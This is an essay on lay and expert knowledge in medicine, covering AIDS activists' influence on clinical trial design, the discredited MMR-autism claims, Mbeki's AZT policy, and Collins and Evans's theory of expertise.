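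The scientific part of this argument was weaker than the moral part. Fauci later said that researchers could find out whether a drug acts on the virus by testing it on the residents of Park Avenue, and that they needed a varied group only to learn how best to use it. In 1991, a study in veterans' hospitals reported that AZT worked less well in "minority" patients. The researchers had combined Black and Latino participants, and had too few of either to draw conclusions about each group.

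The activists were most effective where scientists already disagreed among themselves. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones. A fastidious trial uses similar patients under tightly controlled conditions to get a clean answer. A pragmatic trial takes the messy mix of patients doctors actually see, so that the answer is useful to them. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, picked up the distinction from a book on research ethics and explained it to his readers in 1988.

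The government's statisticians largely took the pragmatic side. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in 1989. Some of it dismayed her, but other parts made her ask why her colleagues were not already doing what it proposed. She then invited activists to join her working group. Her colleague David Byar held that participants could take other medicines without spoiling a trial, provided researchers had assigned participants to the two arms at random. Chance would spread the users of those medicines evenly across both arms, so the comparison would still be fair. He also thought that researchers should include patients with abnormal test results, since doctors would later give the drug to such people and needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

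Pragmatic trials have a drawback. Volberding pointed out that strict entry rules make a trial more efficient, while broad ones make its results apply to more people. A more varied group of patients adds random variation to the results, so researchers generally need more patients to detect the same effect.

### Why researchers needed them

Martin Delaney, a business consultant who had helped smuggle AIDS drugs from Mexico, ran Project Inform, a San Francisco organisation that advised patients on treatments. He had once joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers ended the trial because they judged the drug too toxic. Delaney thought he had made a fair bargain and that patients should decide for themselves whether to accept such risks.

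In 1988, Delaney told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that restricting new drugs to trials was wrecking the trials. Researchers believed the restriction was necessary because otherwise nobody would enrol. Delaney argued that people who joined only to get a drug would lie about their medical history, take other treatments, share pills, and leave if they found out they were on the placebo. If people could get the drug elsewhere, he said, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

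Patients told activists things they hid from their doctors. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP in New York argued that when patients cheated in a trial, it was a sign that researchers had not explained the trial well enough or had designed one that patients did not believe in. Richman objected that researchers were not "completely out to lunch" and that their nurses talked to patients all the time. Fauci nevertheless came to think that activists had "a better feel for what a workable trial was" than the investigators did.

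Activists also influenced recruitment. Project Inform held town meetings and published its views on each new drug, and patients used this advice in deciding whether to join a trial or stay in one. Epstein says that activists became an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Bruno Latour's phrase for something that others must go through to get what they want. Because researchers could not finish a trial without participants, activists had bargaining power that would have worked to some extent even if they had known no virology.

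### What changed

Patients gained access to drugs outside trials in stages. In July 1988, the FDA began letting them import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. That October, more than a thousand demonstrators besieged its headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them. The larger change came in June 1989, when Fauci endorsed parallel track, a plan by Jim Eigo and other New York activists. Once a drug had passed Phase I, people who could not or would not join its Phase II trial could get it free while the trial went on. Fauci said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to make people enrol. Delaney had been saying more or less the same thing.

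Meanwhile, community doctors and patients had started to run trials themselves. Doctors in San Francisco formed the County Community Consortium in 1985, and people with AIDS in New York founded the Community Research Initiative with several sympathetic doctors in May 1987. In New York, people with HIV helped choose which drugs to test and set the policy on placebos.

Their great success was aerosolized pentamidine, an inhaled drug that prevents pneumocystis. In February 1987, researchers working with Fauci's institute rated it a high priority, but they did not begin recruiting patients for more than a year. In May 1987, activists asked Fauci to recommend the drug at once. He refused because there was no evidence that it worked, so they organised a trial themselves. The San Francisco doctors compared three doses and gave nobody a placebo. In 1989, the FDA approved the drug on the results from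 the two groups, the first time it had relied entirely on community research. The activists had been right that the data Fauci rightly wanted could be collected much sooner.

Opinion on trial design shifted at about the same time. In October 1990, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that accepted much of the activists' case. In one, Byar and other statisticians called for more flexible entry rules and for patients to help plan trials. In the other, the AIDS researcher Thomas Merigan wrote that no participant should go without treatment for other infections, and that every arm of a trial should offer care as good as the best available outside it. Many of these practices were already normal in cancer research. Byar recalled that when readers told him they already knew all this, he answered that they had not been using it.

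Activists had to apply more pressure to win seats on committees. In May 1990, a thousand demonstrators gathered at the National Institutes of Health to demand places on every committee that chose which drugs the government would test. They thought that a few virologists were spending most of the money on AZT and chemically related drugs. Police arrested 82 of the demonstrators. By 1995, Epstein reports, activists had votes on those committees. They also took part in FDA advisory meetings and sat on review boards at hospitals and research centres.

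### Fast approval and thin evidence

The activists' own research could go wrong too. In 1989, Delaney organised a trial of Compound Q, an extract of a Chinese cucumber root that killed infected cells in test tubes. The trial had 42 participants and no placebo arm. Two participants went into comas, and the FDA investigated, though it later let the project continue. Delaney defended his "real-world laboratory", but he admitted in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

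A bigger dispute was about how much evidence the FDA should demand before approving a drug. Waiting for deaths took years, so many activists wanted the agency to accept a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. They favoured the T-cell count. Everyone agreed that patients with fewer T cells were closer to death, but Ellenberg pointed out that a measure can predict how ill a patient will become without showing whether a drug has helped. Heart specialists had just learned this from certain drugs for irregular heartbeat, which improved the usual markers of heart disease but tripled the risk of sudden death.

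In 1990, researchers reported on 56 patients who took the drug ddC together with AZT. The trial was meant only to find a safe dose, so it had no control group. But T-cell counts rose by about 120 per cubic millimetre in patients on the higher doses, who had started with fewer than 100. Word spread quickly, and underground chemists began making ddC. By one estimate, as many as 10,000 people were taking it by late 1991, often with their doctors' encouragement.

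An FDA advisory committee accepted T-cell counts as a marker for this family of drugs in February 1991. That July, it recommended the related drug ddI by five votes to two. In April 1992, it voted eight to three for ddC combined with AZT, on condition that further trials confirmed the benefit. Conservatives who wanted less regulation supported the new policy, and some liberal members of Congress who normally sided with patients opposed it. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard doctor on the committee, voted against both drugs. She feared that by 2000 doctors would have many drugs and no way of telling which ones worked.

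She was partly wrong. A completed trial of ddI showed that the drug's effect on T cells had predicted a benefit to patients, and early approval had not stopped the trial from finishing. Her forecast for 2000 was also too gloomy, because a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, transformed treatment in the mid-1990s. But she was right to worry about relying on T-cell counts. Concorde, a large European trial, reported in 1993 that people who started AZT while they were still well kept higher T-cell counts than people who waited, but did not live longer. American doctors had been giving AZT to such patients since 1990, based on a trial that had ended after an average follow-up of 55 weeks.

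In 1988, ACT UP members wrote that it was unethical to use a placebo with any seriously ill group. By 1994, Epstein found, nearly all the treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment had yet proved effective, and many called their earlier position naive. Several leading activists, mostly on the East Coast, had moved back towards strict trials because they wanted hard data about which drugs worked. Others accused them of conservatism and of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent.

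### Patients or experts?

That accusation had some basis. One study of ACT UP in New York described a division between "lay expert" activists, who could argue with scientists, and "lay lay" activists, who could not. The lay experts tended to be white, male and well educated, like most of the researchers they met, and other members resented how easily they gained access. Arguments over this, and over whether to negotiate with officials at all, helped split AIDS organisations in several cities. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the negotiators in any fundamental way, but he found that the negotiators had come to think more like researchers, with more faith in controlled trials and pharmaceutical drugs than in alternative remedies.

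The activists' success was only partly a victory for lay knowledge. Some of what they contributed came directly from being patients or living among other patients. They knew which trials people would join, why participants cheated, and what it was like to have to choose between a study and a medicine. Researchers could have learned this by asking, but mostly they had not. This knowledge resembles what the Cumbrian farmers knew about penned sheep.

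The rest of their knowledge came from study. Harrington's grasp of virology did not come from experience of illness, and neither did the case for broader entry rules, which statisticians and cancer researchers had already worked out. Professionals also helped the movement from the beginning. They included Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist who taught the New York members, and the doctors who ran the community trials. In Collins and Evans's terms, the leading activists had gained interactional expertise, and some had perhaps gained contributory expertise in trial design. But hard study did not guarantee correct conclusions. People who denied that HIV causes AIDS also read the journals closely, and their claims later influenced policy in South Africa.

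In the early 1990s, some activists concluded that better drugs would have to wait for a better understanding of how HIV destroys the immune system. They turned to basic research, and a few spent time observing in government immunology laboratories. Patients know a good deal about being in a trial, but having HIV does not teach them how the virus kills T cells, and Epstein doubted that the activists had any special vantage point in basic research.

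## Two challenges to medical experts that were wrong

In the 1990s some British parents came to believe that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had made their children autistic. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, told parliament that AZT was dangerous, and his government continued to withhold it from pregnant women with HIV. The parents and Mbeki were both wrong, but they made different mistakes. The parents inferred a cause from what they had seen in their own children. Mbeki, who had no such experience, read about the drug and misjudged what most AIDS researchers thought of it.

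### The 1998 paper

Britain introduced the MMR vaccine in 1988. Within a few years, some parents were describing children who had developed normally and then stopped talking, withdrawn from the family and suffered painful bowel trouble. For *MMR mobilisation*, Leach (2005) talked to members of a parents' support group in Brighton. Some parents said they had seen a reaction within hours of the vaccination. Others linked the symptoms to the vaccine later, when they looked back through photographs and health records. Doctors had told some of them that the child just had "toddler diarrhoea", and several said that health professionals had accused them of causing or inventing the symptoms.

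Andrew Wakefield, a gut specialist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, took them seriously. One mother told Leach that she telephoned him, he listened for an hour, and she then found a sympathetic family doctor to refer her children to him.

*Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, February 1998) described 12 children, 11 of them boys, who had lost skills such as speech and also had bowel symptoms. The team examined their bowels with a camera, took tissue samples, scanned their brains, and tested their blood and urine. They reported abnormalities in every child's bowel and proposed that they had identified a new disease. In eight of the children, the parents or a doctor had linked the change in behaviour to the MMR vaccine. The change had begun an average of 6.3 days after vaccination.

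A study like this, with no unvaccinated children for comparison, can describe an illness but can't show what caused it. All 12 children had received MMR, but so had about nine in ten British children. The chance that 12 children chosen at random would all have had it was therefore about 28 per cent ($0.9^{12}$). The paper conceded that it "did not prove an association".

At the press conference, Wakefield recommended separate vaccines for the three diseases until researchers knew more, although the paper gave no support for this. Leach notes that neither Wakefield nor later researchers properly distinguished the effects of measles vaccine given alone from its effects as part of MMR. If the measles virus in the vaccine caused the harm, as Wakefield suspected, a separate measles vaccine might have caused it too.

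The Lancet retracted the paper on 2 February 2010, a few days after the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had ruled on Wakefield's conduct. The Lancet's *Retraction* (2010) says that two of the paper's claims were false: that the children had been "consecutively referred", and that a local ethics committee had approved the tests. The first claim mattered because it suggested that the clinic had not selected the children. The journalist Brian Deer also revealed that a solicitor preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had been paying Wakefield. In *Secrets of the MMR scare*, Deer argues that someone had manufactured the appearance of a link. All this discredited the study but could not show whether MMR causes autism. By 2010, however, much larger studies had found no link.

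### How many coincidences to expect

British children have their first MMR jab soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the year that follows. Some parents will therefore notice them just after the jab even if the vaccine is harmless.

Suppose that 600,000 children are born in a year and that one in 200 of them, or 3,000, is autistic. (These figures are illustrative.) Suppose also that the parents of 1,000 of these children first notice something wrong between the first and second birthdays, at times spread evenly over the year. If 90 per cent of the 1,000 have the jab early in that year, the number whose parents notice the first signs within 14 days of it is

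$1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 35$

That is 35 families a year, or about 350 over the decade between the vaccine's introduction and Wakefield's paper. All of them would be telling the truth about what they saw, and a clinic known to be interested in such cases could easily find eight of them.

Errors of memory probably add to the number of parents who report that symptoms began soon after the MMR jab. Nick Andrews and colleagues reported in 2002 that parents were more likely to recall this timing if their children were diagnosed with autism after the publicity about MMR than if they were diagnosed before it.

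The parents' organisations had a reply to the coincidence argument. David Thrower, a parent who wrote a 100-page review of the research, pointed out that some much older children had also become autistic after MMR. He argued that if the change always followed the jab, whatever the child's age, it could hardly be a coincidence. This would be a good argument if the campaigners had collected cases of autism without regard to the vaccine. But they surveyed parents of vaccinated children with disabilities, and found them through a group for families who suspected a vaccine. Parents whose child had changed before the jab, or had never been given it, had no reason to take part.

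Their evidence about batches has the same problem. Jackie Fletcher, who founded the campaign group JABS, reported that four children vaccinated from one batch all had some degree of autism, and asked how much of this could be coincidence. If a batch supplied 10,000 children and one in 200 was autistic, about 50 autistic children would have been vaccinated from it.

### What the population studies found

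Denmark keeps national records of both vaccinations and diagnoses, so researchers there could make the comparison that the parents could not. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues followed all 537,303 children born in the country from 1991 to 1998, 82 per cent of whom had MMR, and published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002. After adjusting for age and other differences, they found that the risk of autism among the vaccinated was 0.92 times that among the unvaccinated (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). Autism was no more common soon after vaccination than later.

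A second Danish study, by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, followed 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children had 0.93 times the risk of autism of unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

Many parents objected to studies like these. They claimed that MMR harmed only a vulnerable few, whose cases might not show up in a study of half a million children. "They are not looking at our children," a Brighton mother told Leach. This was their best argument, because a population study can never exclude a sufficiently rare effect. It can, however, put a limit on how common the effect could be. About 1 per cent of the children in the 2019 study were autistic, and the top of the interval allows for a 2 per cent increase in that risk, or roughly one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated. The best estimate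 was no extra cases. Hviid's team also looked separately at children who might be more vulnerable, such as those with an autistic brother or sister, and found no added risk among them.

The parents had asked for clinical research too, and some of it at first seemed to support them. In 2002 a laboratory reported finding measles virus in the intestines of many of the affected children. Mady Hornig and colleagues repeated the test in 2008 on 25 children with autism and bowel trouble and 13 with bowel trouble alone. Three laboratories, including the original one, tested the samples without knowing which child each came from. They found traces of the virus in one child from each group.

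### Vaccination and measles

In the mid-1990s about 92 per cent of British children had received MMR by their second birthday. *'MMR talk' and vaccination choices* (Poltorak, Leach and colleagues, 2005) puts the figure for early 2004 at 79.8 per cent, and at 71 per cent in Brighton and Hove. Measles spreads so easily that about 95 per cent of people must be immune to prevent outbreaks.

Poltorak's team interviewed 23 Brighton mothers at length. Only four were fully confident in the MMR vaccine, though 12 had given it to at least one child or meant to. Most of those who worried about MMR thought three vaccines at once were too much for a small child's immune system. Some thought it suited most children but not theirs, because of eczema, asthma or allergies in the family. Mothers talked about MMR constantly with one another, and a mother who dismissed the worry risked seeming to dismiss her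 friends.

The interviews are evidence against a simple deficit model. Those who had read most about the vaccine often ended up less certain, and some of those who vaccinated did so because they felt they knew too little to refuse. One single mother had put off the vaccine for about six months and would have preferred separate vaccines, which she could not afford. She reasoned that her daughter was probably less likely to become autistic from the vaccine than to catch measles without it, and that she would rather have an autistic child than lose her. Her decision was sensible even though she overestimated the risk of autism.

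Children who missed the vaccine in those years stayed vulnerable as they grew up. A measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 infected more than a thousand people, many of them teenagers, and one man died. England had 2,911 confirmed cases in 2024, the most since 2012, and in 2025 a child died in Liverpool. In January 2026 the World Health Organization announced that the United Kingdom had lost its measles elimination status. In 2025 the United States confirmed more than 2,000 cases, its highest total in over three decades, and three people died. It confirmed more than 1,000 additional cases in the first months of 2026.

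Collins and colleagues oversimplify when they call the recent epidemics the "predictable outcome" of the revolt against MMR. Uptake in England had recovered to about 93 per cent by 2014 before it fell again to about 89 per cent, and the later decline has other causes too, including that some families have difficulty getting appointments. The scare clearly contributed to the outbreaks among teenagers, but it is much harder to say how much it contributed to cases among children born fifteen or twenty years later.

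### The quarrel in science studies

The revolt helped prompt Collins and Evans to write their 2002 paper. They thought the government was right to follow the epidemiologists and keep using the vaccine. A parent who sees a child change after a jab has an experience that Collins and colleagues call "emotionally overwhelming but statistically meaningless". Unlike a farmer, who may learn about sheep on a particular fell by working there, a parent cannot learn the rate of autism in a population by watching one child.

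Collins and colleagues complain that many of their colleagues took the parents' side and have never reconsidered. Much of their evidence comes from meetings. Evans's notes of a 2008 workshop at Lancaster record Brian Wynne and Jerry Ravetz saying that the parents were asking "relevant questions" which officials had unreasonably dismissed. They also cite the papers by Leach and by Poltorak's team as published examples of this view.

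Neither paper says that MMR causes autism, and neither advises parents to refuse it. Poltorak and colleagues wanted officials to talk with parents instead of just sending them leaflets. Their advisory panel included both a campaigning parent and an official from the Department of Health. Leach describes the parents' surveys and reading as "citizen science". In Leach's account, the parents and their doctors examined individual children to find out what was wrong with them, while the government's scientists studied populations to protect a vaccination programme. Leach thinks each side therefore failed to address the other's questions, and that officials claimed more certainty than their studies justified.

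Some of the parents' questions were relevant. They knew their children were in pain, and doctors who dismissed the bowel symptoms, whatever had caused them, were ignoring useful information. It was also reasonable to ask whether a vaccine could cause harm in rare cases. In 1992 the government had withdrawn two brands of MMR because the mumps virus in them occasionally caused meningitis. The parents also asked how much risk to a few children would be acceptable to protect the rest, a moral question that officials preferred to avoid.

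But Leach's contrast between two kinds of research obscures the main dispute, which was about a rate. If MMR makes some children autistic, vaccinated children must be autistic at least slightly more often than they would otherwise have been. Doctors cannot show this by examining vaccinated children one at a time, however carefully. Poltorak and colleagues write that the population studies "claim not to show an association", and they don't mention the first Danish study, published more than two years earlier. The criticism from Collins and colleagues is fair on this point, because somebody who defends a question as relevant ought to tell readers when it has a good answer.

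### What Mbeki relied on

Doctors had good evidence by 1999 that AZT could protect babies from catching HIV from their mothers. In a trial published in 1994, women with HIV took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The share of babies infected fell from 25.5 to 8.3 per cent. A shorter and cheaper course later halved the infection rate in Thailand. In South Africa, about 70,000 babies a year were catching HIV from their mothers. The government planned a pilot site in every province but shelved this in late 1998 because of the cost.

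A government may decide that it can't afford a drug, and the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian observed that this argument didn't dispute the science. On 28 October 1999 Mbeki shifted the argument from cost to safety. He told the upper house of parliament that "a large volume of scientific literature" found AZT so toxic that it was a danger to health. He asked his health minister to investigate and urged members to read the literature on the internet.

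Mbeki's interest had begun with a newspaper debate between Des Martin, president of the country's society of HIV doctors, and Anthony Brink, a lawyer with no medical training who called AZT "a medicine from hell". Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, cites a report that acquaintances drew Mbeki's attention to the debate in March 1999. Mbeki also read a manuscript by Brink that collected passages about the drug's dangers from scientific papers and left out its benefits. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *Aids and AZT*, Brink was believed to have directed him to a website promoting the theories of Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who held that HIV does not cause AIDS and that AZT itself does the damage.

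AZT can be toxic, and it made some patients in the first American trial anaemic. But taking it for a few weeks or months in pregnancy is very different from taking it for years, and the question was whether the benefit to the baby outweighed the harm. Martin Weinel, a sociologist at Cardiff who studied the case, searched for peer-reviewed papers that clearly concluded it did not. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (2008), he reports finding one, published in November 1999, after the speech. None of the papers that Brink cited on mothers and babies had reached that conclusion.

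Mbeki later described ploughing through papers "with dictionaries all around me" and telephoning the health minister to ask what words meant. The American AIDS activists had started in much the same way, but then spent years arguing with researchers. Weinel was told that Mbeki briefly consulted a few scientists at a South African medical university and kept in touch only with those who agreed that AZT was too toxic.

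Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, explains why reading alone is a poor guide. A lay reader can often understand what a paper says but will find it much harder to know whether anybody in the field believes it, because researchers settle that largely in conversation, at conferences and in one another's laboratories. In May 2000 Mbeki appointed an advisory panel of 33 people, about half of whom denied that HIV causes AIDS or that drugs like AZT could help. A South African scientist told Weinel that these 16 or so people were nearly all the dissidents there were, while the other members were a small sample of the world's AIDS researchers. Anyone who judged by the panel would have thought the field was evenly divided.

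### Counterfeit controversies

Weinel calls a disagreement like this a counterfeit scientific controversy, a public dispute that does not reflect real uncertainty among the relevant experts. He compares it to someone waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and sending out a press release. Newspapers might report the claim and worried people might campaign for a ban, but a government would be foolish to act on it.

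He proposes four tests, and says that a controversy is counterfeit if it fails any of them:

- The claim has to fit with science as a whole, even if it would overturn some part of it. A theory that aliens helped to create HIV does not.
- The person making it needs relevant expertise, which can come from experience as well as from formal training.
- Somebody must have done work that supports it, such as an experiment or systematic observation.
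- Experts must still be arguing about it, and not have already considered and rejected it.

In Weinel's view, Mbeki failed the test of expertise, while Wakefield had enough expertise but no research to support what he said at the press conference. Both verdicts are open to question. Weinel judges only Wakefield's 1998 claims, but by 2002, when public alarm was greatest, Wakefield and his allies could point to laboratory studies that seemed to support them. A minister applying the tests then would have had to ask whether those studies had convinced other experts. It is also odd to test Mbeki's expertise, since he said he was passing on the warnings of medical researchers. If Duesberg, who had much better credentials, had made the same speech, AZT would still have been just as useful to pregnant women.

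The last test is the one that matters in the South African case, and Weinel's account of a physics dispute shows why. In 1992 Joseph Weber, a pioneer in the search for gravitational waves, lobbied the American Congress against paying for a new and very expensive detector. He said that his own cheaper design was sensitive enough, and he had published papers to support this. Nearly all his colleagues had rejected the claim during the 1980s, but they had done so in conference discussions and had not bothered to write their objections down. A politician who read the journals would therefore have thought the claim was still in dispute, although physicists considered the matter settled.

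A politician can avoid this mistake without knowing any virology by asking a range of specialists what most of their colleagues think. The parents' mistake was harder to correct. Many had begun by asking doctors and had come away feeling insulted. To correct it, they needed a comparison with children who had not had the vaccine.

In his published reply, *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, Brink takes Weinel to mean that giving AZT to pregnant women is "incontestably safe". Weinel had made the weaker claim that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Weinel also allows that Mbeki could legitimately have refused the drug for other reasons, such as a wish not to depend on foreign drug companies. Voters could then have argued about that openly. By presenting his decision as a response to scientific doubt, Mbeki made it look as though voters had nothing to decide until the scientists had finished.

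### The cost of delay, and the activists who went to court

Weinel estimates that three years of delay led to 105,000 avoidable HIV infections, assuming that 70,000 babies a year were catching the virus and that the drug would have protected half of them. The estimate also assumes that a national programme could have reached every mother from the first day.

Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard made a more careful estimate in 2008. They compared the number of people who received HIV drugs in South Africa between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have reached, using neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as a guide and allowing for a gradual start. They then multiplied the difference by the average benefit of the drugs. They concluded that about 35,000 babies had caught HIV unnecessarily, and that more than 330,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life, were lost because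 there was no timely treatment programme. That is under seven years per person, because the drugs of the time would have postponed most of these deaths rather than prevented them.

The result depends heavily on how fast South Africa could have expanded treatment, and Botswana is a much smaller country that had a lot of foreign help. But Nattrass, also writing in 2008, reached a similar figure for deaths by comparing the rest of South Africa with the Western Cape, which had defied national policy and started its own programmes. She calculated that if the rest of the country had kept pace with the Western Cape, there would have been about 343,000 fewer deaths and 171,000 fewer infections between 1999 and 2007.

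Lay activists did the most to end the delay. The Treatment Action Campaign, founded in 1998, included many people with HIV and taught its members how the virus and the drugs worked. Nattrass writes that Mbeki and his health minister accused defenders of the drugs of being salesmen for the big pharmaceutical companies. But the campaign had spent years attacking the companies' prices, and in 2001 it had supported the government when dozens of companies sued to block a law that would make medicines cheaper.

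Later that year the campaign took the government to court, together with a paediatrician and a children's rights group. The case concerned nevirapine, a newer drug that needed only one dose for the mother in labour and one for the baby. The manufacturer had offered it free for five years, but the government allowed it only at two pilot sites in each province, so most doctors in public hospitals could not prescribe it. The campaign won in the High Court in December 2001 and in the Constitutional Court in July 2002. (Weinel gives the date as 2003 and the drug as AZT.)

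The judges noted that South Africa's medicines regulator had registered the drug and that the World Health Organization recommended it, and did not try to work out its toxicity themselves. They ordered the government to let public hospitals use it without delay. Gumede records that in November 2003 the cabinet approved a plan to provide HIV drugs through a national network of treatment centres.

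## Collins and Evans's theory of who is an expert

People often have to decide whom to believe on a technical question they cannot settle themselves, as the South African judges did in the nevirapine case. Collins and Evans wanted a theory that people could use to decide whose advice to value and why, even while the specialists were still arguing. They set it out in their 2002 paper and have revised parts of it since.

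### From truth to experience

The second wave of science studies had undermined the usual reason for believing scientists, which was that they have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans ask why, in that case, anyone should value a scientist's advice more than anybody else's. Their answer is experience. Someone who has worked on a problem for years usually judges claims about it better than someone who has not, even when nobody yet knows which claims are true.

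Collins and Evans want this answer to deal with both the Problem of Legitimacy and the Problem of Extension. If the public will not accept decisions that credentialed experts make alone, governments should include other people who know something relevant. Requiring relevant knowledge also limits who is included. Hill farmers may qualify because they have worked with sheep, but a local dentist would not qualify on that basis.

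Some colleagues objected that we can identify the experts only "after the dust has settled", when everyone knows whose claims won. Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress, after the experimenter's regress that Collins had found among physicists. They accept it as a point about history, but argue that it doesn't help a minister who has to choose advisers now. Ministers already decide who counts as an expert before disputes are resolved, so sociologists who have studied knowledge for thirty years might as well help them decide well.

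Collins and Evans say that they like a society in which the people who work on an esoteric science judge what is true in it, and they assume that most readers do too. They don't try to prove that experience deserves this weight. One commentator asked whether they would also let only trained gallery-goers judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. They answered that artists make art for people to experience, which gives its audience a claim to judge it that the audience of physics lacks. This is a fair reply about gravitational waves, but it would be weaker about a vaccine or a reactor, which people have to live with, and Collins and Evans agree that sciences like these need different treatment.

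Collins and Evans also argue that finding political influence in science is no reason to add more, even if letting in everyone's politics might seem fairer. They compare science with the courts, where a researcher who finds that outside influences affect verdicts does not recommend more of them. The Edinburgh brain anatomists made observations that matched their politics, but nobody thinks the anatomists should have consulted the town's politicians about the structure of the brain.

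### Where the line falls

Collins and Evans distinguish people who have specialist experience of a question from people who don't, whatever certificates either group holds. Older accounts separated certified scientists from everybody else. Collins and Evans base their distinction on how somebody joins a core-set. A physicist who starts searching for gravitational waves takes no further examination, so she is formally no better qualified than thousands of other physicists. Long experience of the problem among other people who work on it comes to distinguish her. If that experience makes her an expert, a farmer or a patient with comparable experience can be one too.

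One of Collins and Evans's examples concerns the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. A British committee of scientists concluded that it was safe as long as farm workers took the right precautions. The workers replied that nobody could take those precautions under actual spraying conditions. Estimating the danger required both the committee's knowledge of toxicity and the workers' knowledge of spraying.

The same argument excludes most scientists. Collins and Evans say that on any particular question, scientists from other specialisms are "indistinguishable from the citizenry as a whole". A geologist has a citizen's say about a vaccine but no special authority, because she learns about vaccines from simplified accounts, much like everyone else.

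*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, argues that this goes too far, because studying one part of science in detail teaches general lessons about the rest. Collins and Evans call such knowledge "referred expertise", a term they introduced to explain how managers can run large scientific projects. A manager cannot do most of the work she oversees, but she has done comparable work elsewhere and knows what it involves. If that experience helps a manager, it should also help a geologist reading a vaccine trial, at least a little. Collins and Evans left the question of how much weight referred expertise should have for later work.

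### Ownership and skill

Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms. The farmers would lose an owner's say in what happens to the sheep but would still belong in the core-set.

Collins and Evans use the difference to divide a public decision into a technical phase and a political phase.

| | Technical phase | Political phase |
|---|---|---|
| What entitles someone to take part | Relevant skill | A stake in the outcome |
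| How politics enters | Unseen, through the scientists' own work | Openly |
| Could a survey or vote stand in for the participants? | No | Yes |
| Could they send somebody else? | No | Yes, a solicitor for example |

A government can hold a vote to find out whether villagers want a quarry, but it cannot use a vote or a questionnaire to collect the farmers' knowledge of sheep, because what the farmers can usefully say depends on what the scientists try next. For example, a questionnaire written in June 1986 would not have asked about the fenced plots where scientists later tested bentonite.

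The political phase often has to come first. A court that bans a chemical must in effect believe one group of toxicologists over another. Collins and Evans treat this as a political decision about how to act under uncertainty, and they expect the scientists to settle the toxicology afterwards.

### Combining what different experts know

Specialists who have something to offer each other often cannot talk to each other. Collins and Evans propose four theses about what to do, which in plainer words are these:

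1. Two groups of experts can combine their knowledge if only one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. Only the group that has it can take responsibility for combining the knowledge.
3. The group that lacks it should have a representative with enough interactional expertise to make sure that the combining is done with integrity.
4. Anyone who translates between two fields needs interactional expertise in both, though this is not enough by itself. (A translator also needs something like the skill of a teacher or a novelist, which they admit is hard to explain.)

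On this view, the ministry's scientists in Cumbria should have learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them, but the farmers had no matching duty to learn radiochemistry. Collins and Evans think the farmers might have done better with a Greenpeace scientist or Brian Wynne himself as their translator, a role the American AIDS activists filled for themselves.

This kind of representation is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can exercise a skill through someone else. A translator whom the farmers had briefed could have told the ministry that penned sheep lose condition. But if an official had then asked about a different fell in a different month, the translator would have had to go back to the farmers.

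Collins and Evans also overstate what the farmers knew. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on "(mildly radioactive) grassland", because the nuclear plant had been there since soon after the war. But the farmers could not see caesium and had no instruments to measure it, so they can have learned little from grazing sheep on contaminated grass that they would not have learned on clean grass. Their skill with sheep, pasture and markets is enough to qualify them for the technical phase by the theory's own standards.

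### Judging the people

Most people have no specialist experience of most questions, so they have to judge the people who make the claims. Collins and Evans call this discrimination. Someone who can't follow the science can still ask whether a scientist seems honest, has been reliable before, contradicts himself or stands to gain.

Collins and Evans use the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, one of its founders, had excellent credentials and knew far more about the subject than almost anyone who dismissed him. People who followed the news could still tell that other scientists had tried cold fusion and given up on it. Collins and Evans think this was a sound judgement about scientific opinion, and that a brilliant scientist from another planet could not have made it.

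Some discrimination is local, as when the Cumbrian farmers distrusted statements from Sellafield because they had dealt with the plant for decades. Collins and Evans warn against extending this to the trust people rely on every day. Wynne had described apprentices in the radioactive materials industry who felt no need to study radiation because they understood their workplace well enough to judge how far to trust their employer. Collins and Evans point out that one could say the same of the apprentices' trust in their bank, yet nobody would call them experts on banking.

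Everyday discrimination between experts works only if people get a fair picture of what specialists think. Readers of British newspapers got one about cold fusion, but anyone who relied on Mbeki's advisory panel did not.

### Why not astrologers?

On a simple reading of the theory, an astrologer who has drawn up charts for thirty years should have something to contribute in the technical phase, because she has a skill that few people could imitate. Collins and Evans admit they have trouble explaining why she doesn't. They write that choosing experts requires judging which fields are relevant and who is good within them. Their theory is about the second judgement, and they have "almost nothing to say" about the first.

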